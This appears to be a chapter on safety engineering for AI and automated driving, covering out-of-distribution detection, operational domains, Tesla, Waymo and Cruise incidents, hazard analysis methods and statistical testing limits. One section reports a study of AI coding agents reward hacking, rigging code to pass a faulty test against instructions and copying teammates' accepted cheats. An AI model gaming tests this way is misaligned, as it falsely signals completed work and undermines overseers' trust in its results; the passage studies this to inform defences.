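Out-of-distribution detection covers methods that look for inputs unlike those a model was trained on. Such inputs can occur inside the ODD as well as outside it. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the model to have learned it. The model may also have failed to learn a European sign because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score. A location check would show that a car was in China but would not detect either problem with European signs.

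Departures from the domain often involve covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the relationship between inputs and correct labels, p(y|x), does not. A stop sign means the same thing at night, but a model trained on daytime pictures receives darker images with less contrast. Hodge and colleagues trace such shifts to causes including blurred cameras, mountings that have begun to vibrate, software errors that mix up Celsius and Fahrenheit, and fog thicker than the designers expected. The training data may also lack some conditions from the start because they were too dangerous or expensive to record.

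### A scoring rule and its threshold

A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. One common rule uses the model's own confidence. For an image x, a classifier produces a number zₖ for each class k and converts these numbers into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The score s(x) is the largest of these probabilities, and the detector raises an alarm when s(x) < τ, where τ is the threshold.

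Suppose a sign classifier has three classes: stop, give way and speed limit. A clear stop sign produces the numbers 5, 1 and 0, which give a score of 0.98. An unfamiliar sign produces 2, 1.5 and 1, which give a score of 0.51. With a threshold of τ = 0.9, only the unfamiliar sign triggers an alarm.

To choose τ, developers can run the classifier on in-domain images that they kept out of training and pick the value that, say, 1% of those images score below. This sets the false alarm rate at about 1%. A higher threshold catches more departures but causes more false alarms. Developers can estimate the false alarm rate from in-domain images alone, but they need examples of departures to estimate how many the detector misses. That second estimate holds only for departures similar to the examples.

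This rule has a serious weakness because the probabilities must add up to 1 across the known classes, so the classifier cannot output "none of these". A picture that resembles no sign might produce three low numbers, such as −5, −9 and −10, but these also give a score of 0.98 because only the differences between them count. If a network confidently mistook street art for a bus, the check would not detect the error.

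Other rules measure how far an input lies from the training data. The anchor-point score that Christensen and colleagues used to derive a domain from flight records could serve this purpose. Wrongly excluding 10% of ordinary states may be acceptable when engineers are drafting a domain, but that rate would be far too high for a monitor that checks every second.

### Why most alarms can be false

Departures are rare in a well-chosen domain, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a detector checks the shuttle's camera once a second, and the images are outside the domain for one second in every 10,000. The detector catches 95% of the images from outside and raises a false alarm for 1% of those from inside. A million seconds of driving, or about 278 hours, then gives:

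| | Seconds | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 100 | 95 |
| Inside the domain | 999,900 | 9,999 |

About 99% of the alarms are false, and they come roughly every 100 seconds. In general, the probability that an alarm is true is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of time spent outside the domain, d is the share of departures that the detector catches, and f is the false alarm rate.

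Raising fewer alarms would make each one more credible, but more departures would be missed. If the scores inside and outside the domain follow bell curves of equal width, setting the threshold so that half the alarms are true would reduce the share of departures caught from 95% to about 54%.

Another option is to wait for three alarms in a row. If errors in successive seconds were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one in a million checks and still catch 0.95³, or 86%, of departures that last three seconds. But successive images are very similar, so low sun that causes one false alarm will probably cause several more. Waiting also delays the response, and at 20 km/h the shuttle travels 11 metres between the first alarm and the third. Ryan and McDermid leave open whether a system could tolerate a brief departure, or even fairly frequent ones.

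The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the system responds to an alarm. The shuttle could slow down slightly every few minutes without much harm, but passengers would soon abandon a shuttle that stopped that often. Human drivers may also learn to ignore a warning that is nearly always false. It therefore makes sense to use a mild restriction when there is weak evidence that the shuttle has left its domain, and to stop only when the evidence is stronger.

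### What a detector cannot learn

Some errors remain however much data the developers collect. Suppose that a uniformly grey picture can come either from mist that the ODD permits or from fog that it excludes, and that such pictures make up 2% of the images inside the domain and 30% of those outside. If the detector raises an alarm for grey pictures, its false alarm rate is at least 2%. If it does not, it misses at least 30% of departures. The general result for any detector is

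false alarm rate + missed departure rate ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

Here P is the distribution of inputs inside the domain, Q is the distribution outside it, and TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. More images from the same camera cannot improve on this limit, but a different sensor might. For example, a sensor that measures visibility directly could separate mist from fog.

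Developers also do not know Q. A detector has to accept nearly all ordinary inputs, and it will always miss a new condition that produces only inputs it accepts. Data from inside the domain cannot rule out such a condition. Any guarantee about detection therefore needs an assumption about which departures can happen, for example that their images will differ measurably from the training images. A claim that a detector catches 95% of departures is incomplete unless it describes the departures tested.

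The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating a detector already in use on public roads, the system that Tesla's driver-assistance feature, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, uses to recognise when poor visibility has degraded its performance. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the suspected problem as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately, in an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. In March 2026 the regulator moved to a more detailed engineering analysis, in which it plans to examine whether detection works and whether drivers get enough time to respond. The file that opened this stage lists one fatal crash (NHTSA, 2026). In July NHTSA was still requesting information from Tesla (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation has not yet established a defect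 or produced a detection rate.

### Autopilot outside its intended roads

With Autopilot, an earlier Tesla driver-assistance system, the main problem was enforcing the domain. In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can make recommendations but cannot impose rules, investigated the crash. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), it asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to add safeguards that would limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that manufacturers had done so.

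In March 2019, a very similar crash killed another driver in Delray Beach, Florida. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), the owner's manual described Autopilot as designed for limited-access highways without cross traffic. The road in Delray Beach had 34 side roads and driveways within 5 miles, but the software allowed Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

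The driver switched on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the impact, at 69 miles an hour (111 km/h). For the last 7.7 seconds the car detected no force from the driver's hands on the wheel. It gave no warning, because at that speed the first one would have come after about 25 seconds, or 770 metres. Neither the driver nor the car braked.

Tesla argued that ODD limits are "not applicable" to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. This has some basis, since Level 2 does make the driver responsible for supervision. But it depends on drivers supervising well, and the NTSB cites its own investigations and outside research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation. The NTSB also found that current Level 2 systems could identify the type of road and check whether it was suitable. The car could therefore have detected that it had left the domain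 its manufacturer defined, but nothing enforced the limit.

The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the lorry driver, who failed to give way, and to the Tesla driver's inattention. It named Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot as a contributing factor, along with NHTSA's failure to develop a method of checking manufacturers' safeguards. In response to the earlier recommendation, NHTSA had said that it had no plans to develop such a method and would act if it found a pattern of defects.

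NHTSA did later find a pattern. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports a review of 956 crashes, of which 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
- In 145, the car left the road in low-grip conditions, such as on a wet surface.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off automatic steering by accident.

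Some of the low-grip crashes involved use outside Tesla's recommendations. The review also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

The regulator's more detailed analysis, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), casts doubt on the driver as a last line of defence. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible, it was visible for at least 5 seconds, which is about 150 metres at the speed of the Delray Beach car. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These figures come only from crashes, so they do not show how often attentive drivers prevented one. They also do not give a crash rate, because Tesla received data mostly from crashes in which airbags or similar devices deployed,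 and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all vehicles equipped with Autopilot, about 2 million in the United States, to improve driver warnings and the controls on using the system. By January 2026 it had updated 98.8% of them, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But in April 2024, on the day it closed its original investigation, NHTSA had opened another into whether the remedy worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The new investigation also covers use in environments for which Autopilot was not designed, a problem the NTSB raised in 2017.

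### When stopping creates a hazard

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. For a shuttle on a park path, stopping is usually enough. A car that stops at a city junction may block traffic and fire engines, and one that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to large parts of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo robotaxis stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Friedman (2025), in *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage*, reports that the company had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Waymo blamed the unusual scale of the outage, paused its service and resumed it the following afternoon. It also said that cars sometimes asked remote staff to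 confirm it was safe to proceed, and that a surge in these requests had delayed the answers.

The domain therefore included a dark traffic light, and according to Waymo the cars could recognise one. The response failed because the cars shared a limited number of remote staff. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each car in a fleet of 1,000 sends one request per hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Answering them keeps about 8 people busy. If a power cut makes every car send a request every 2 minutes, the same service needs 250 people. A test with one car at one dark junction would not reveal this problem. The number of traffic lights out at the same time was a relevant condition, and to that extent the domain was also poorly defined.

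O'Kane (2025) reports in *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout* that Waymo responded with a software update to help its cars cross such junctions "more decisively". Fewer requests would mean fewer stranded cars, but also fewer chances for a person to correct a mistake. This resembles the trade-off between false alarms and missed departures.

After stalled Waymo cars added to gridlock on 4 July 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked California for standards on robotaxis during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. Such rules would make where a car stops a safety matter, even if the car has hit nobody.

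In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Construction zones are temporary, but the order excluded a whole type of road. This narrows the domain imprecisely, but it is easy to enforce because a vehicle can identify a freeway from a map more reliably than it can recognise every temporary road layout with a camera.

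That same week, on 18 November, Waymo tracked an approaching storm, reduced its fleet and then paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction in San Francisco and the water disabled another, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Waymo was monitoring the right condition, but a regional forecast cannot show which street will flood first. Avoiding the water would have required the cars to recognise it ahead of them or Waymo to withdraw them sooner.

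## Listing the ways a system can fail

A system can also fail inside its domain, in conditions it was designed to handle, so engineers need a systematic way to search for hazards. Three methods are common, and automatic emergency braking shows how they differ. Suppose a car has a camera with a neural network that detects pedestrians, a radar that detects obstacles, and a computer that applies the brakes if either sensor reports someone in the car's path.

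### Starting from the parts

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military introduced in the late 1940s, starts from a list of parts. For each part, engineers write down its failure modes, meaning the ways it can fail, and work out how each would affect the whole car. Many then score each failure mode from 1 to 10 on how severe its effect is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect in time. They multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. The scores below are invented.

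| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity × frequency × difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dirt covers the lens | Car relies on the radar alone | 9 × 4 × 3 = 108 |
| Radar | Reports an obstacle that isn't there | Car brakes hard and may be hit from behind | 7 × 5 × 6 = 210 |
| Computer | Freezes | No automatic braking | 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 |
| Brakes | Apply too little force | Car takes longer to stop | 9 × 2 × 5 = 90 |

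The product of the three scores is only a rough guide, because the scores are ranks, not measurements. A rattling sensor cover with scores of 3, 4 and 3 would get 36, the same as a frozen computer that could kill someone. In 2019 the American and German car industry bodies AIAG and VDA replaced the product in their joint handbook with a priority table that gives most weight to severity.

FMEA also considers one failure at a time. A dirty camera does little harm while the radar works, but it is dangerous if the radar fails too, and an FMEA table has no row for that combination.

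### Starting from the accident

Fault tree analysis handles combinations. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the launch system of the Minuteman missile. The analysis starts with the event to avoid and works down to its causes. An OR gate means that any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means that all the causes must occur together. Here is a small tree, with an invented probability for each occasion on which a pedestrian steps in front of the car:

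- The car does not brake for the pedestrian (OR)
  - Neither sensor detects the pedestrian (AND)
    - The camera misses the pedestrian: 0.01
    - The radar misses the pedestrian: 0.02
  - The computer fails: 0.0001
  - The brakes do not respond: 0.00005

If the events are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of the probabilities below it, so both sensors miss the pedestrian with probability 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. At an OR gate, it is 1 minus the probability that none of the causes occurs:

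1 − (1 − 0.0002)(1 − 0.0001)(1 − 0.00005) ≈ 0.00035

The car therefore fails to brake about once in 2,900 occasions. The tree also shows the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of events that cause the accident. Here they are failure of both the camera and the radar, failure of the computer alone, and failure of the brakes alone.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose snow covers both sensors on 0.0005 of occasions. This is a separate cause under the OR gate, and it more than doubles the total risk, to about 0.00085, or once in 1,200 occasions, even though it appears negligible beside the camera's own failure rate.

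Each harmful event also needs its own tree. To reduce needless braking, the designers might require both sensors to agree before the car brakes. The car would then not brake if either sensor missed a pedestrian, so the system's probability of missing one would rise from 0.0002 to 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.03.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes component failures from system failures, in which parts that all meet their requirements interact in a way nobody anticipated. Its examples include the Chernobyl accident and the 737 crashes. Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers often overlook such failures because they draw the system's boundary too narrowly, leaving out the people and organisations around the machine.

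Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find these failures. It treats safety as a problem of control and has four steps:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what sends each command and what information comes back.
3. For each command, look for situations in which it would be unsafe.
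4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

In the third step, analysts consider four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the command to brake, they might produce this table:

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The car does not brake for a pedestrian |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The car brakes hard for a harmless metal plate, with a lorry close behind |
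| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car starts to brake when it can no longer stop in time |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The car releases the brakes while someone lies in front of it |

The case in the last row can occur without any broken part. Suppose the computer releases the brakes two seconds after an emergency stop, because the designers assumed that the driver would have taken over by then. If the driver is too shocked to press the brake pedal, an automatic car left in gear will creep forward, even though the sensors, computer and brakes all worked as specified. An FMEA of the parts would not include this accident, and a fault tree would include it only if somebody had already thought of it.

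STPA gives analysts a grid to fill in, but they still have to imagine the situations in which a command would be unsafe, and the grid covers only the commands in their diagram. STPA also produces no probabilities, so engineers may still need a fault tree to check whether a design meets a maximum failure rate.

### Why learned components resist listing

Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so engineers train a network instead of writing rules. The training images stand in for the specification, and they may contain no one lying down, wearing a carnival costume or carrying a mattress. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that AI systems often lack explicit functional requirements. Without them, engineers may not agree on whether a particular output is a failure.

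A network also does not divide into parts with known functions. A wheel bolt holds a wheel in place, but a single weight among millions has no function that an engineer could enter in an FMEA table. Researchers have found patterns of activity inside language models that correspond to recognisable concepts, but they are far from a complete list of a model's parts and what each one does.

Engineers can treat the whole network as one part and list its failure modes by output. A pedestrian detector, for example, can miss a person, report one who isn't there, give the wrong position or respond too late. This list is short and probably close to complete. But it doesn't identify which people the network misses, and engineers need to know this before they can correct the fault or exclude the conditions that cause it from the ODD.

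Failures of a learned component are also systematic, so they recur whenever their trigger does. This undermines the multiplication in a fault tree. Suppose the designers replace the radar with a second camera and a separately trained network, and each network misses 1% of pedestrians. An AND gate gives 0.01 × 0.01, or one joint failure in 10,000. But both networks may find the same pedestrians difficult. If θ(x) is the probability that either network misses pedestrian x, the probability that both miss a randomly chosen pedestrian is

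E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Eckhardt and Lee derived this relation in 1985 for separately written versions of a program. The variance term measures how much difficulty varies between cases. Suppose that 99% of pedestrians are easy, with a miss probability of 0.001, and 1% are hard, with a miss probability of 0.9. Each network still misses about 1% of pedestrians. The probability that both miss the same pedestrian is 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.9², or about 0.81%, which is 81 times the fault tree's estimate.

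### What hardware methods can still do

Khlaaf argues that AI researchers have borrowed FMEA and fault trees without their underlying assumption that parts fail at random and at measured rates. When applied to a learned component, these methods do not uncover the design problems that cause systematic failures. They focus on parts, so they also miss behaviour that emerges only in the whole system. Khlaaf suspects that the term "software FMEA" has misled some AI researchers, because it usually refers to industrial controllers and programmable chips. Khlaaf recommends whole-system methods, including STPA and the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, and accepts FMEA for hardware components within such a framework.

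The two-camera example supports Khlaaf's objection to the probabilities. The objection is weaker against using FMEA only to list failures, because an analyst does not need a failure rate to write down that a detector can miss a person, detect one who is not there or put one in the wrong place.

Bloomfield and Rushby think hazard analysis is feasible for AI systems with a specific function, although it may need new methods. They suggest considering how a careless or malicious person in the same role could cause harm. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations on Twitter, and within a day users had trained it to post racist messages. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that Microsoft should have anticipated this. Their approach works well where the system replaces a person, but it is less likely to reveal errors that few people would make, such as mistaking street art for a bus.

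There is also some evidence that STPA helps. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied it to a machine-learning system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice. In both cases they found social and organisational hazards that nobody had recognised before. However, these results cannot show how many hazards the analyses missed.

Any list of failures for a generative model will also need frequent revision. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* explains that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and some unexpected behaviours only in tests that resemble real use. A company that builds a product on another company's model may not control updates to that model, and an update can make the list out of date even when the product's own code hasn't changed.

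### Known and unknown hazards on the road

The car industry has a separate standard for hazards that arise without a fault. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". It deals with gaps in a specification and limits on performance, which it calls functional insufficiencies, and with foreseeable misuse. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas, shown here with examples for emergency braking:

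| Area | Scenario | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known and not hazardous | A pedestrian crosses in daylight and the car detects them |
| 2 | Known and hazardous | Low sun dazzles the camera while a parked van blocks the radar |
| 3 | Unknown and hazardous | Another car throws a pedestrian into the lane, and nobody has considered this |
| 4 | Unknown and not hazardous | A pedestrian carries a mattress, which nobody has considered but the car handles well |

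The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the risk that remains after all safety measures (the residual risk) is acceptable. Engineers can deal with a known hazard by improving the system or excluding the condition from the ODD. They search for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and driving, and each discovery moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI in road vehicles. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs of an AI component, systematic errors and hardware faults. It also provides guidance on deriving safety requirements for the component, managing its data sets and monitoring it after release. Engineers can then look for defects in the data, such as the lack of people lying down in the training images, and trace them to hazards. The guidance gives engineers more places to look for possible failures,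 but following it does not prove that their list is complete.

### Estimating how much is missing

Nobody can count unknown hazards directly, but the failures already on record give some indication of how many more to expect. I. J. Good published a method in 1953 that developed an idea of Alan Turing's. If testers have recorded N failures and N₁ kinds of failure have occurred exactly once, then

probability that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ N₁/N

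The estimate comes from comparing each recorded failure with all the others. A failure would count as new only if no other failure on the list were of its kind, which is true of exactly N₁ of the N failures. The fraction N₁/N is therefore an estimate of the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind.

Suppose testers drive 500,000 km, record 200 failures of the braking system and sort these into 38 kinds, of which 12 occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of an unlisted kind is 12/200, or 6%. The system failed once every 2,500 km on average, so a failure of an unlisted kind should occur about once every 42,000 km. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each travel 40 km a day would have nearly ten such failures a day. If engineers corrected all 38 known kinds without introducing new ones, the system should still fail about once every 42,000 km.

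The estimate is uncertain because there are so few failures. If 6 kinds of failure occurred exactly twice, an approximation Esty published in 1983 gives a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 11%.

The method assumes that the failures are independent and that the next one comes from the same mix of conditions as the earlier ones. It therefore does not apply if the testers drove in summer and customers drive in winter, or if 50 of the failures happened in one rainstorm. Retraining the network also changes the mix, so testers must start a new count.

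The estimate of how often new kinds of failure will occur also depends on how people sort the failures. If they treat every failure as unique, the estimate is 100%, and if they put them all under "missed pedestrian", it is zero. They should therefore set the categories before counting. The estimate also leaves out failures that nobody notices, and it doesn't measure how severe the new kinds will be.

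### The Cruise crash

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how much harm one unconsidered failure can do. A pedestrian crossed against the signal in front of a Nissan with a human driver and, in the next lane, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Nissan hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the taxi, which ran over her and stopped. The taxi then moved off and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

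Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan then implied a collision, but the software did not account for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other. The software began to lose track of her soon after the Nissan hit her.

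The pedestrian landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. Exponent, the engineering firm that wrote the technical report, calculates that braking at that moment would have just avoided contact. The car sent its first braking command about half a second later and hit her at 30 km/h. Exponent nevertheless concludes, in the version released by Cruise (2024), that the collision "may not have been avoidable" and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

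The dragging is harder to excuse. According to Exponent, an attentive driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking. The robotaxi moved off because of a chain of errors:

1. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to locate objects could see only the pedestrian's raised leg.
2. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.
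3. For a side impact, its rules called for pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mistake in its map led it to keep going.

The vehicle started moving again about 0.05 seconds after it stopped, too soon for remote staff to intervene. It stopped a second time only because its wheels were slipping, and the software did not detect that a trapped person was causing the slip.

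Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so an FMEA of broken parts would not have predicted the dragging. The behaviour was also systematic, since Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 copies of the driving system and estimated that all had the defect. The company's description, which NHTSA quotes, mentions collisions with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Cruise said it based the recall on "a new analysis" of the car's behaviour after the collision.

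The investigators did not review Cruise's overall safety process, so it is unclear from their reports whether its hazard analysis had included such a case. But the software had no adequate response to it. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, notes that staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", but says that pedestrians thrown into other lanes are quite foreseeable.

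A hazard list does not need to predict the exact sequence of events, which was unusual in this crash. The entry "the car moves while a person is underneath it" would cover this crash and many others. An STPA of the command to pull over could have led to that entry, because analysts must consider when giving the command would be dangerous. They could then have required the car to stay still after any collision that might involve a person until someone had checked. The need for this requirement is easier to see after the crash, but Koopman's proposed remedy, a brief wait for remote assistance, is simple.

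Koopman suggests that the immediate pull-over may have been a response to criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic. If so, a fix for one problem caused another, as the fire suppression system did in the earlier example.

Lists of failures also depend on honest incident reports. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The company later admitted to providing a false record and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

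### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Developers increasingly run teams of AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. Agents in a team can fail together in ways that tests of a single agent do not reveal. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied one such failure, reward hacking, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly.

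Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke the rules to pass the faulty test.

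Teams shared a file containing their members' earlier submissions. In most experiments, an automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not, so it labelled cheats "accepted". The results below come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, after a message that code passing the tests is accepted | 44% |
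| Shared file contains only honest work | 4% |
| Shared file contains an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Shared file contains a cheat that an AI reviewer has assessed | 34% |

The reviewer had rejected 171 of the 172 cheats in the last row, and about a third of the agents still cheated after seeing them. A rejected cheat could therefore still influence agents if it stayed in the file.

A fault tree that used the single-agent rate would be badly wrong, because the shared file means the agents' failures are not independent. In a team of 16, a rate of 7% means about one agent will cheat on average, and the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%. If that agent's cheating is accepted and the other 15 then cheat at the 94% rate, about 14 of them will do so in the next round.

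Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

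Better tests of single agents would have revealed part of the problem. The message about acceptance alone raised cheating from a few per cent to 44% among agents without teammates. In the same experiment, only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty file and no such message. Testers who used the exact instructions from real deployments would have found the message's effect, but they would also have needed to include other agents' accepted work to find the 94% rate.

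Warnings from honest agents helped most before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it had been accepted. Vaid therefore recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. In STPA terms, accepting a cheat is a command that the system gives when it should not.

The experiments do not show how often such cheating starts or spreads in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. Developers therefore cannot assume that a result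 for one model or task will hold for another.

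## What failure-free testing can show

Once engineers have listed a system's hazards and failure modes, they still need to find out how often the failures happen, so they run the system and count them. Even if they see no failures, the test only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit is often higher than people expect.

### The bound from a clean record

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ times per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is

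P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt)

The higher the rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. To get a limit at confidence C, engineers find the rate at which a clean run would have a probability of only 1 − C. Solving e^(−λt) = 1 − C gives

λ ≤ −ln(1 − C)/t

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the failure rate is at most about 3/t. At 99%, it is at most about 4.6/t. The 95% means that a system with a rate above 3/t would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests. It is not the probability that this particular system is below the limit, which also depends on what the engineers knew before the test.

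*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) applies this to the integrity levels of IEC 61508. SIL 4 requires a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, and demonstrating that at 95% confidence takes 300 million hours without a failure. Demonstrating a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years of continuous operation. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft from the earlier example flies 3 million hours a year, so it would need 1,000 years without a failure to reach that total.

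For an AI agent, counting runs makes more sense than counting hours. If each run fails with probability p, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1% per run. A company that runs the agent 10,000 times a day could still have about 100 failures a day.

### After a failure

Testers also need a rule for what to do when the system fails. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear reactor's protection system that had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence takes 4,603 demands without a failure. If the system fails during the test, engineers must correct the fault, and restarting the same test from zero seems strict enough.

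Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient, because an early failure is evidence of poor quality. They calculate that a failure on the 1,000th demand should be followed by a further 5,635 clean demands, while a failure on the last demand requires only 2,033 more, because the system had worked well until then. These figures assume that the correction does not introduce a new fault.

Unlimited repetition of the test would also let a bad system pass. An agent that fails in 1% of its runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. A developer who repeats the 300-run test 14 times on the unchanged agent has about a 50% chance of getting at least one clean result. A clean record is therefore weak evidence unless the developer also discloses the failed attempts.

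### Assumptions behind the bound

The calculation is valid only if four conditions hold:

- The tests match the operational profile, meaning that each kind of situation comes up as often as it does in real use.
- The system stays the same.
- The trials are independent.
- The testers notice every failure.

The operational profile matters because a clean record mainly reflects the most common situations. Suppose the park shuttle completes 300 clean trips, only 6 of them in rain. Those 6 trips rule out only failure rates above 39% in rain. If the shuttle moves to a town where a fifth of trips are wet, up to 8% of all trips could fail there even if dry trips never fail. Engineers therefore need both a stated domain and the frequency of each condition within it.

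A single unusual input can make records from an old site misleading about a new one. Ladkin describes software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred at the old site but sometimes occurs at the new one, the old records will be misleading, even though the two sets of inputs are otherwise identical.

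An update breaks the second condition. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests to be run on the software version that the claim covers, and requires some road testing for every version. Suppose a system runs for a million hours without failing, then runs for another 10,000 without failing after an update. The full record would support a limit of about 3 failures per million hours, but the new version's record supports only 3 per 10,000 hours. To count the earlier hours, the developer must show that the update cannot have raised the failure rate inside the domain. This is plausible for a small change to an isolated part, but retraining a neural network can alter its response to any input.

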